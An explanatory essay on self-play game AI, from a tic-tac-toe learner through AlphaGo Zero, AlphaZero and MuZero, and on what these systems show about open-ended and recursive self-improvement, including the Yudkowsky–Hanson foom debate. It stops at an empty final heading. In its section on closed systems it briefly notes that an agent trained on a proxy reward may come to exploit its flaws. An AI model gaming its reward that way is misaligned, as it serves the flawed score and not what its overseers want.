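# Self-taught game-playing AI as evidence about open-ended self-improvement

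## What "self-taught" and "self-improvement" mean

Self-taught game-playing systems are programs that learn a game by playing it, usually against copies of themselves, without studying games between people. The idea is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program among the early demonstrations that feedback on performance could change a machine's later behaviour. A more recent landmark is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described as "its own teacher". It began with random moves and within days beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

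If a program can overtake every human Go player without human lessons, perhaps a system could keep improving its own abilities in the same way outside games, in engineering, science or AI research itself (part of which AI systems already do). How strongly Go supports that possibility depends on what exactly improved in the program and what people had to provide first.

### A learner for noughts and crosses

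Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. Reward here means only a number that training is designed to increase, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto open their textbook on the subject with noughts and crosses, and *Reinforcement Learning in Tic-Tac-Toe*, a small public program, implements the learner from that chapter. The program keeps a table with one entry per position, an estimate of how good the position is for the learner. A won game has the value 1, a drawn or lost game 0, and every other position starts at 0.5. On its turn the program looks up the positions it could reach and moves to the one with the highest value. One time in ten it moves at random instead, so that it sometimes tries moves the table underrates. After each move that it chose by value, it corrects the table:

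V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the earlier position, s′ is the later one, and α is a small number that sets the size of the correction. If α is 0.1, the first time the learner moves from an ordinary position (0.5) to a won one (1), the ordinary position's entry rises to 0.55. When a later game reaches that same position, the entry for the position just before it rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over thousands of games, these corrections spread backwards from the end of the game towards the opening, without anyone telling the program which moves were good.

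The rule for choosing moves (highest value, with one random move in ten) is the learner's policy. A table of values is enough for noughts and crosses, which has only nine squares. Go has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which allows about 10^172 arrangements, so Go programs replace the table with a neural network, an adjustable formula that can estimate values for positions that were not in its training. Both games also need a simulator, a program that computes what happens after each action. For noughts and crosses, this is a few lines of code that place the mark and check for three in a row, so playing a million practice games takes very little computing time.

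In self-play, the learner's opponent is a copy or an earlier version of itself. Both play badly at first, so each faces an opponent of about its own strength, and the opponent gets harder to beat as the learner improves. This improvement can stop, however. Noughts and crosses is a draw when neither side errs, so two copies that both defend perfectly gain nothing from playing each other further.

### What "without human instruction" rules out

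The noughts-and-crosses program learns without records of human games and without advice, such as a hint to take the centre square. The phrase "without human instruction" excludes only these two things, but it is still a demanding standard. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues point out in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that earlier self-play programs for chess, checkers and backgammon relied on hand-designed descriptions of the position, and that some also used human-chosen piece values or trained against existing programs.

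People still supply a good deal. Somebody wrote the rules into the simulator, decided what counts as success, chose a table as the form of memory, and set α and the rate of random moves. The choice of reward is easy to overlook. In the program above a draw earns 0, the same as a loss, so nothing in the numbers favours blocking the opponent once a win is out of reach. Score a win +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the same code can learn to defend. (With those scores the game is also zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain equals the other side's loss.)

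AlphaGo Zero had comparable help. Silver and colleagues report supplying the exact rules, a scoring method, an input laid out like the board, and the board's symmetries, and they took the network's design from image recognition. Go is a favourable case because a computer can apply its rules without error any number of times. A robot that folds laundry has no exact rules to work from, and someone has to decide how to score a folded shirt.

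### Three kinds of self-improvement

"Self-improvement" can mean that a system gets better at a fixed task, acquires new tasks, or improves the process by which it learns. People often cite results about one of these in arguments about another.

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, use a robot that learns to grasp. If the robot updates its grasping policy from failed attempts, it grasps better. Suppose it also identifies that its data contain too few cases of objects slipping, changes how it gathers practice, and keeps that change for later training. It has then altered the process that produces the skill. In symbols, let x stand for what the learner has acquired, φ for the procedure that updates it, and D for experience:

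x(t+1) = U(x(t), D(t)), with U following procedure φ(t)

φ(t+1) = R(φ(t), x(t), D(t))

Ordinary learning changes x but not φ. In noughts and crosses, x is the table, and φ consists of the correction rule, α and the rate of random moves. Even if a million games fill the table with excellent values, φ stays the same.

Self-play blurs the line a little, because the learner practises against copies of itself and so gets better practice as its skill improves. But the training procedure (copy the player, play, correct the values) stays as its designers wrote it. Similarly, *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) considers a fixed training procedure that repeatedly refits the components that score a robot's behaviour, and treats those updates as part of running the existing mechanism.

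Evidence that a system has improved at a fixed task leaves the other two questions open. For new tasks, the relevant evidence is transfer, meaning better performance on tasks the system did not train on. *Who Improves the Robot?* discusses Eureka, a system that writes reward code for robots. Eureka optimised a reward separately for each of 29 tasks, and its developers tested each resulting policy on the task it had trained for. Success on these tests is therefore evidence of improvement at fixed tasks.

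Showing that learning itself has improved requires a different experiment. The old and new procedures must each train the same starting learner with the same resources, and the new one must produce better results. Han and colleagues call for this comparison, as does *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which frames the question as whether the new procedure "teaches better".

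An AI agent can get better at its tasks without getting measurably better at improving other agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite the code of another and kept the seven rewrites that raised its score. The gains carried over to four sets of tasks not used in the selection. But when an improved agent was given the job of rewriting agents, they could not distinguish its performance from that of the original rewriter. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the final scores for the two sides of this comparison as about 0.780 and 0.782.

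Liu and colleagues also report a positive result from MetaRSI-v1. Starting from the same point, a revised improver added 7.2 points in the second round, while the unrevised one added 4.9. Over five rounds, the revised improver added 26.2 points and the unrevised one 20.7, with gains shrinking in both cases. This is evidence of a better learning process in one setting, and it shows that progress can slow even with a better improver.

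The distinction matters most for the best-known argument about self-improving machines. I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design a still better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets this loop as feedback in technological development, which can run through people, AI agents and computing infrastructure together and doesn't require a single program to edit its own code. Each round of gains must still increase the capacity to make the next. Skill at a game doesn't do this by itself, because a perfect Go player may be no better than a beginner at designing Go-playing programs.

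### Open-endedness

We can also judge whether a system keeps improving by looking at what it produces. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended to an observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the T-th product after studying the first t, and let E denote the average over chance.

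- The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has studied, something harder to predict is still to come.
- The system is learnable if, for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Studying more of the past always helps in predicting what comes next.

Two imaginary televisions illustrate why both novelty and learnability are necessary. One shows random static. The observer soon learns a good statistical model of static, and after that nothing on the screen is novel. The other switches now and then to an arbitrary new channel, which stays novel, but the observer can't use past channels to predict the next one.

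Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero. Its products are the successive policies that emerge during training. These policies are novel to expert players because they include winning moves that professionals would rarely make, and learnable because people who study AlphaGo's play get better results against it. Hughes and colleagues add that the achievement is narrow, because self-play of this kind cannot by itself discover science or technology that combines insights from different fields. The rules of the game keep the search tractable, and people find the policies interesting largely because people invented the game.

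Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. AlphaZero, a later program in the same line, would never produce a novel policy for an observer who already knew perfect play and measured each policy's win rate against it. An average club player would at some point stop being able to follow the system's play, and the system would no longer be learnable for that player. Taken literally, the novelty condition requires endless surprises, which a finite game cannot supply, but the paper also allows for systems that are open-ended up to some time horizon. AlphaGo qualifies in that sense even though its task and learning algorithm stay fixed. Open-endedness of this kind is therefore not evidence of new tasks or better learning, even if the paper is right that any superhuman general intelligence must have it.

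### When a closed system can improve

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks where new knowledge could come from in a closed system, one that exchanges no information with the outside world. An agent learns inside the system, and an outside observer judges its performance but cannot send the judgement back in. Schaul calls this self-improvement when the agent's own outputs influence its later learning and its performance keeps rising, and gives self-play as a prototype. Ren and colleagues use the term more narrowly, reserving "true self-improvement" for systems that rewrite their own logic, heuristics or learning algorithms. The noughts-and-crosses program meets only Schaul's definition.

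Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if three conditions hold, including that the feedback is informative enough to learn from and aligned with what the observer wants. The observer's judgement is outside the system, so the agent has to learn from a proxy such as a reward function, and over a long run it may come to exploit flaws in a badly designed one. Reinforcement learning can use feedback to correct behaviour but cannot correct the feedback itself. Board games mostly avoid this problem because their rules define winning. The nearest equivalent elsewhere is a verifier, a procedure that checks answers automatically, such as a proof checker in mathematics. Schaul uses mathematics as an example but concedes that it avoids most of the difficulty.

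The next condition is coverage, which means that the agent's experience must be broad enough to include the situations the observer cares about. A self-taught learner generates its own data and can end up playing only a small part of the game. Accurate feedback doesn't prevent this, because the learner may never try the best move even if the reward would rank it correctly. Making one move in ten at random is a crude remedy, but it is adequate on a board of nine squares, which allows at most 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements.

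The remaining condition is sufficient capacity and computing power. Schaul treats this as a practical and perhaps temporary concern. He cites cases where fairly simple reinforcement learning methods, given enough experience and compute, solved problems once thought out of reach.

This position paper rests on argument and precedent. Its conditions also depend heavily on the word "sufficiently". Nobody can say in advance how broad the coverage must be for a task like scientific research, so the conditions are more useful for diagnosing why a system stalled than for predicting that one will succeed. In 2024, Schaul judged that none of the existing training methods for language models had adequate feedback for a closed system. Human preferences are aligned by definition but come from outside the system. A learned model of those preferences can sit inside the system, but the agent can exploit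 the model.

Schaul proposes training an agent on many narrow language games, each with a reliable score, and eventually letting it invent games and choose which to play. An agent that modifies its own internals would be a further step. The feedback condition gets harder to meet along this path, because no rule determines which games are worth inventing in the way that a game's rules determine who won. Schaul leaves open whether a substitute, such as the agent's rate of learning, would keep the process broad and on target.

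## AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero

Programs had been improving through self-play for decades before AlphaGo Zero. Samuel's checkers program adjusted its score for a position to bring it closer to the score it computed by looking a few moves ahead, an early form of the correction rule in the noughts-and-crosses learner. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM used a later version of that rule to train TD-Gammon, a neural network that played backgammon against itself and reached master level. Similar methods did much worse at Go. Silver and colleagues cite two self-play programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, that never got past weak amateur play, even though NeuroGo's designer had built Go concepts such as territory into its network. AlphaGo Zero used a much deeper network and added a search through possible continuations to the training loop.

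### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Its input is the position s, meaning the stones on the board now and in the seven preceding positions, plus whose turn it is. Its output has two parts:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and v is a predicted result between −1 (the player to move loses) and +1 (the player to move wins). Training starts from random weights, so at first both outputs are meaningless.

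Before each move the program runs a tree search, which consists of 1,600 simulated lines of play from the current position. At every step of a simulation it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

N(s, a) counts how often earlier simulations took move a in position s, and the sum runs over all moves b available there. Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached, P(s, a) is the prior probability the network assigned to the move, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves with a high prior probability that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

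When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds the position, runs the network on it once, and includes the resulting v in the averages for all the moves that led there. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the true result, as determined by the rules, instead of v.

The program then converts the visit counts into new move probabilities, π, with π(a) proportional to N(a)^(1/τ). For the first 30 moves of a practice game, τ is 1, so the program picks each move with probability equal to its share of the visits, which makes the games varied. After that, τ is close to zero, and the program plays the most-visited move. It also adds random noise to the prior probabilities at the current position, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gives very low probability.

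At the end of the game the rules determine the winner. Every position in the game gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. The third, scaled by a small constant k, penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual games.

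After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces that network in generating practice games.

### Why search gives the network something to learn

In a hypothetical position with three moves, A, B and C, the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search visits them 400, 1,100 and 100 times. Dividing these counts by their total, 1,600, gives training targets of about 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06, so the highest probability moves from A to B.

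With natural logarithms, the middle term of the loss is about 1.10 for these numbers, and it would fall to 0.78 if the network's probabilities matched the targets exactly. Training therefore raises B's probability and lowers the other two. If the network had predicted v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training would raise v as well. When a similar position comes up again, the search starts from better probabilities and spends more of its 1,600 simulations on promising lines of play.

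A small but consistent difference in value between B and A is enough to produce this strong preference over many simulations. The search always visits the move with the highest sum in the selection rule, so the three sums are nearly equal by the end. With c = 1, solving for Q shows that B's average value was only about 0.04 higher than A's, on a scale from −1 to +1.

The new target is usually better than the network's own output because it contains information that the network did not use. The network produces the probabilities p in a single pass over the position, while the search applies the exact rules to work out what the board would look like many moves later. Later positions are often easier to judge. For example, a group of stones that might be captured has by then either been captured or escaped. Averaging also helps. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement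 Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, argues that a network's errors tend to cancel when the search averages over many positions, whereas the older search method in chess programs passes the largest errors up to the top of the tree.

An untrained network's values are worthless, so the first reliable information comes from late in the game, where simulations reach finished positions and return true results. Over successive rounds, this information spreads back towards the opening, much as it did in the noughts-and-crosses table.

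Policy iteration is a classic method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. With an approximate network, however, not every round is guaranteed to help. If the network's evaluations are wrong in the same way for all the positions along some line of play, the search will repeat the error, and only the results of real games can correct it. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, counts TD-Gammon and AlphaGo among advances that came mainly from experiment and engineering, with some intuitions to explain them and many theoretical questions still open.

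The improvement from search can be measured in Elo, a rating scale from chess on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. After AlphaGo Zero's longest training run, which lasted 40 days, its network was rated 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move and 5,185 when it used search. Taken literally, that gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. Search was still finding much better moves than the network alone, so the network could still learn from it.

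### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. It overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, after 36 hours and beat it 100 games to 0 after 72 hours. A second run used a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting version beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used some hand-designed inputs.

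Silver and colleagues also tested whether learning from human games would have worked better. They trained an identical network to predict human players' moves. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one did (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Past a certain level, success at matching human moves is a poor guide to success at winning. The self-taught program rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later dropped some of them for new variations. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost at once.

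Press reports understated the computing power used to train AlphaGo Zero. Scientific American's *AI versus AI* gives four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, as the training hardware, but the finished program used those four chips to play. Optimising the network alone took 64 GPU workers, and generating the games took far more computing power. At 0.4 seconds a move and roughly 200 moves a game, 4.9 million games add up to about 12 years of play. Fitting that into three days means running around 1,500 games at once.

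Silver and Hassabis give most of the credit for AlphaGo Zero's gain to the new self-play algorithm, but people also redesigned the network, and that mattered a great deal. In one experiment, DeepMind trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games. Switching to the newer type of network from image recognition added over 600 Elo points, and merging the separate move and value networks into one added about 600 more.

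### AlphaZero: one algorithm, three games

AlphaGo Zero still had some design choices that suited only Go. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in December 2017, removed most of them so that the same program could also learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training examples from each position. Chess and shogi lack these symmetries because pawns move only forwards, so AlphaZero didn't use them, even in Go. It predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games are often drawn. It also dropped the 400-game test between networks and always generated games with the latest network. DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings automatically for Go, but used the same settings for all three games in AlphaZero, except for the amount of random noise, which it scaled to the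 typical number of legal moves.

DeepMind used the same AlphaZero algorithm for each game but trained a separate network from random weights, so no skill carried over from one game to another. Each training run used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Nobody tested whether learning chess made it easier to learn shogi. This is evidence of a general method for acquiring narrow skills, but it leaves open whether those skills transfer.

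| Run | Self-play games | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
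| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were traditional champion programs whose scoring rules people had refined over many years. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo in under two. The short times reflect the 5,000 chips used in training as much as the algorithm, and AlphaZero played 44 million games, far more than any person could. In the matches, AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, each with a minute per move, so the results compare whole systems and not just algorithms.

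AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. It used its network's move probabilities to focus on a small number of promising lines, and it gained more from extra time per move than either Stockfish or the shogi program Elmo did.

### MuZero: learning the rules that the search needs

AlphaZero's search depends on a perfect simulator. It uses the rules to compute the position after each imagined move, to list the legal moves there, and to recognise when an imagined game is over. Outside board games such a simulator rarely exists. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three uses with a learned model. The resulting program, MuZero, has three functions, which DeepMind trained together:

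s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

The function h turns what the program has observed so far, such as board positions or screen images, into a hidden state s⁰, which is an array of numbers. Given a hidden state and an imagined action, g returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. Like AlphaZero's network, f produces move probabilities and a value. The search is almost the same as AlphaZero's, except that it moves between hidden states instead of real positions.

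To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has actually played and feeds the next five real actions through g, one after another. At each step it compares three predictions with what happened: the reward with the reward received, the move probabilities with the search's visit shares at that point, and the value with the later outcome. The loss adds up these errors:

l = Σ [l^r + l^v + l^p] + k‖θ‖², summed over steps 0 to 5

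This loss does not require a hidden state to resemble a board. The hidden state could omit a pawn entirely, as long as the model's predictions of rewards, moves and results stayed accurate. Predicting only these three things is much easier than predicting every pixel of the next screen image, which earlier systems had attempted.

MuZero's training still depended on the rules of the game, although it is often described as learning without them. A game program ran every practice game, applied each move played, listed the legal moves in the current position, and determined the result. The search could not use this program to look beyond the current position, so MuZero had to learn the game's dynamics from experience. It still needed a source of almost unlimited, easily generated experience and a correct reward.

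MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go, it performed slightly better while using less computation per position. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 for training. MuZero's model learned from searches lasting about 0.1 seconds, but in Go it matched AlphaZero's perfect simulator even in searches of up to 10 seconds.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games, again with separate training for each. These are single-player games, so MuZero did not play against itself and the difficulty did not rise with its skill. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, its median score was 2,041%, against 1,921% for the best previous system. Training took 20 billion frames per game, or over ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A variant designed to learn from less data used 200 million frames per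 game, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median of 731%.

The average includes some complete failures. MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753, and 0 in Pitfall, where the human scored 6,464. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must complete a long sequence of correct actions before earning any points. A learner that starts with random actions almost never gets that far, so it has no reward to learn from, and planning with a learned model doesn't help it find one. Schaul's coverage condition fails here even though the game's score is perfectly accurate.

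Search also helped less in Atari than in Go. Scores improved slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that a less accurate model might be the reason. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation per move, which suggests that by the end of training the network had learned much of what search would otherwise add. In Go, longer searches kept improving play throughout training, and they helped much more than in Ms. Pac-Man, the Atari game DeepMind used for comparison.

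### What people supplied

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules inside the search | Exact | Exact | Only the legal moves in the current position |
| Program to run practice games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | Win or loss | Win, draw or loss | Win, draw or loss; points in Atari |
| Input | Recent positions, laid out as a board | The same, plus special rules such as castling and repetition | Recent positions, or the last 32 screen images and actions |
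| Search settings | Tuned for Go | Shared across games, with noise scaled to the number of legal moves | AlphaZero's settings in board games, fewer simulations in Atari |
| Limit on long games | 722 moves | Based on typical game length | 30 minutes of play in Atari |

People also designed the network, the search, the loss and the schedule for reducing the size of training updates. Before AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, DeepMind re-tuned the search settings using the network from the three-day run, so some of the project's progress came from adjustments between runs.

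Each system used less game-specific help than the one before. This is progress towards generality, but researchers made all of it. Neither AlphaGo Zero nor AlphaZero played any part in designing its successor.

### How strength grew with compute

If each improvement from self-play made the next one easier, we might expect a program's strength to grow faster as training went on. The most careful measurements come from games much smaller than Go, where researchers can compare a program with perfect play.

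Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Board sizes ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve, with no progress at first, then a steady climb, then a plateau. Jones then plotted a frontier from the best result across all the networks at each level of compute.

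Where the frontier was rising, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The frontier stopped rising only at perfect play. Jones had wondered whether strength would jump when a network learned some key insight, but the curves were smooth.

Equal gains in Elo therefore require multiplying compute by the same factor. Gaining 1,000 points takes 100 times the compute, and gaining 1,500 takes 1,000 times. A stronger player generates better practice games, but these curves already include that feedback, and each further gain still required the same multiple of compute. People also had to provide larger networks to stay on the frontier as smaller ones levelled off.

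The compute needed grew predictably with board size. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about 7, and the compute needed for any improvement over random play by about 4. From 3×3 to 9×9, the compute for perfect play grew by a factor of over 100,000. Jones could predict the frontier on larger boards from the smaller ones, and the errors shrank quickly as the fit included more small boards. If the pattern continued to the commonly used 11×11 board, perfect play there would take about 49 times the compute of 9×9.

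Jones also found that training and search can substitute for each other. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a player search about 15 times less during a match and play equally well. This fits the training loop, in which the network learns to produce the search's results directly. For any given network, playing strength also followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, so extra search eventually helped little. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) used Jones's data to show that a curve fitted to results from smaller searches could accurately predict playing strength with larger ones.

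Other games gave the same general pattern with different numbers. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate parts of the board. They converted Elo ratings r into a playing strength γ = 10^(r/400), so that a player's expected score against an opponent is γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). In both games strength grew as a power of network size N, when compute was plentiful, and of training compute C, when the network was the best size for the budget:

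γ ∝ N^0.88 and γ ∝ C^0.55 (for Pentago the first exponent was 0.87)

An exponent of 0.55 means a gain of about 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, less than half of Jones's figure for Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, though they point out that Jones varied the depth of the networks as well as their width. As in Hex, the trend held until play was nearly perfect. In Connect Four, the largest networks came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver.

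The two power laws together predict the best network size for a given compute budget, and they suggest that the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were too small. Larger networks might have played better with the same compute. This evidence is only suggestive for Go, since the power laws come from simple networks on small games.

All these Elo ratings assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, which fails in games like rock-paper-scissors. Jones checked for this by rating every player against a single top player, and got noisier but similar curves. A high rating still describes results only against the opponents a program has played, and it did not reveal the losing positions that researchers later found in strong Go programs.

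Larger networks do not always play better, either. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that in checkers and in Oware, an African board game of sowing and capturing seeds, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. At least in Oware, agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so strength had not peaked because play was already perfect.

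Their explanation is based on how often a self-taught player sees each position. In Connect Four, games branch out from a common start, so early positions recur often and most late ones are rare. Networks there predict the results of common positions best, even though those results are the hardest to calculate. In Oware and checkers, many different games converge on a fairly small set of endings, so some late positions are also very common. The larger networks got better at these late positions, which matter less for winning, and worse at important early ones. The two patterns are linked across four games, which does not prove that one causes the other. But the explanation fits how self-play works, because the learner's own games determine how often it trains on each position, and nothing ensures that the frequent positions are the important ones.

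## What people concluded from AlphaGo Zero

Nobody seriously disputed that AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman play without studying human games, but people have disagreed ever since about which parts of the result would hold outside Go. In May 2026, the introduction to *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the AI researcher Eric Jang, called AlphaGo still the "cleanest worked example" of search, learning from experience and self-play.

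### Yudkowsky: rapid gains from a simple design

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI system could suddenly outstrip the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could do so by repeatedly improving itself, which they came to call "foom". By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson thought that a system's architecture mattered less than accumulated knowledge of each field and the specialised components that many companies would build and sell to one another. On this view, no laboratory could get far ahead, because each would depend on everyone else's work.

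In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the new program counted against Hanson on all of this. Go players had spent centuries developing tactics and standard corner sequences and teaching them to children. If such knowledge protects the world against sudden gains by machines, a program without it should have struggled to catch up. DeepMind discarded all of it and still built a stronger player, working alone, quickly, and with a simpler design than before. In about two years, computer Go went from programs that had never come close to beating a professional to programs no human could challenge.

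Yudkowsky found AlphaGo Zero striking because its gains were abrupt even without recursive self-improvement. He had based most of his case for foom on what happens when a system improves the process that improves it, but here researchers had only simplified and improved an architecture. He also pointed out that humanity took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days, even though the rules of Go contain everything a player needs to work out good play.

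DeepMind's experiments support the point about architecture, since two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points when the training games stayed the same. But Yudkowsky couldn't claim to have predicted the result, and he admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. He also agreed that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system.

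Yudkowsky's essay includes the best reply to his own argument. Outside games, much of what people know is facts about the world that they collected slowly, and fast thinking may not be a substitute for collecting them. He considered this a dangerous assumption to rely on, and wanted people to write it down and watch for evidence against it. Go can't provide that evidence, because a program can play Go games quickly and in parallel. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, around 1,500 at a time, but a ten-year drug trial can't be sped up that way.

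The speed also depended on DeepMind's budget. If strength in Go grows with compute roughly as Jones found in Hex, each equal gain in strength requires multiplying compute by the same factor. A project that starts small can increase its compute a thousandfold in a few years, but it can't keep repeating that increase.

### Hanson: one more general tool

Hanson replied that the foom debate was about breadth. He accepted that an economy based on AI might grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the world economy. He argued that progress is often rapid in narrow fields but had been slow on average across all fields, and he estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

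Hanson placed AlphaGo Zero among the many general tools in computer science that have simple designs and beat people at particular tasks. A sorting algorithm, for example, can put a million names in order faster than any clerk, and linear regression can find a trend in data that nobody could find by eye. Having one more such tool is weak evidence about how many we need.

Hanson agreed that architecture matters a great deal inside a simple tool. He saw large software systems as different, because engineers solve most problems by combining many tools, and managing the combination becomes the main difficulty. For a team to foom by discovering a new tool, that tool would have to be the last one missing, and a few obvious combinations of it with the others would have to handle nearly every task. Hanson doubted this, though he conceded that neither side could easily prove the other wrong.

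As a test, he proposed looking at how complex the strongest and broadest existing systems are. The human brain is arguably one, and AI systems of comparable breadth would be others once they existed. Until then, researchers could study the broadest AI systems available, even if they were far below human level. A reader of the exchange suggested two kinds of evidence that would support Yudkowsky's view: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

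In his reply, Hanson counts tools without considering how much each one replaces. AlphaGo Zero's network and search made a collection of hand-designed Go features unnecessary. People do chemistry and computer programming with more general abilities that evolved for other reasons, so an AI might also become competent in many fields at about the same time. Hanson's defenders can answer that the brain may work like a carpenter, who can build almost anything by combining a few dozen tools. A program that learned one game at a time could not show which view is right.

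### What makes Go unusually easy to learn

Hanson's objection would apply to any single tool, but other critics focused on Go itself. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Scientific American that the method would fail on "more ill-structured problems" such as language and robotics. These have many more possible situations and lack a clear objective function (a formula for the reward). A program can determine who won a game of Go by counting, but it has no such way to check whether a summary is fair or an answer was useful.

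AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed Go's convenient properties in *AlphaGo, in context*, a May 2017 essay about the earlier AlphaGo. The rules fully determine the result of each move, both players see the whole board, and the number of possible moves is finite. A perfect simulator is available. Games last only about 200 moves and the winner is quick to establish, so a program can play an enormous number of them. Karpathy's last item was the large archive of human games. A few months later, AlphaGo Zero did without the archive but still relied on all the other properties.

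These properties affect how a system learns. AlphaGo Zero's search produces an improved set of move probabilities for every position, so the network gets a correction at each move. The simplest reinforcement learning for language models learns only from the final result. As explained in the introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, it must work out which of over 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) made the difference.

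Etzioni's prediction was too strong, since developers later applied reinforcement learning to language models. They mostly started with models that had already learned language from people, and with tasks whose answers a program could check, which gave them a substitute for the result of a game. In MuZero, a learned model replaced the simulator inside the search. Researchers may therefore be able to replace each of Go's conveniences, but they have to find the replacement, and its quality limits what the system can learn.

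### Marcus: how blank was the slate?

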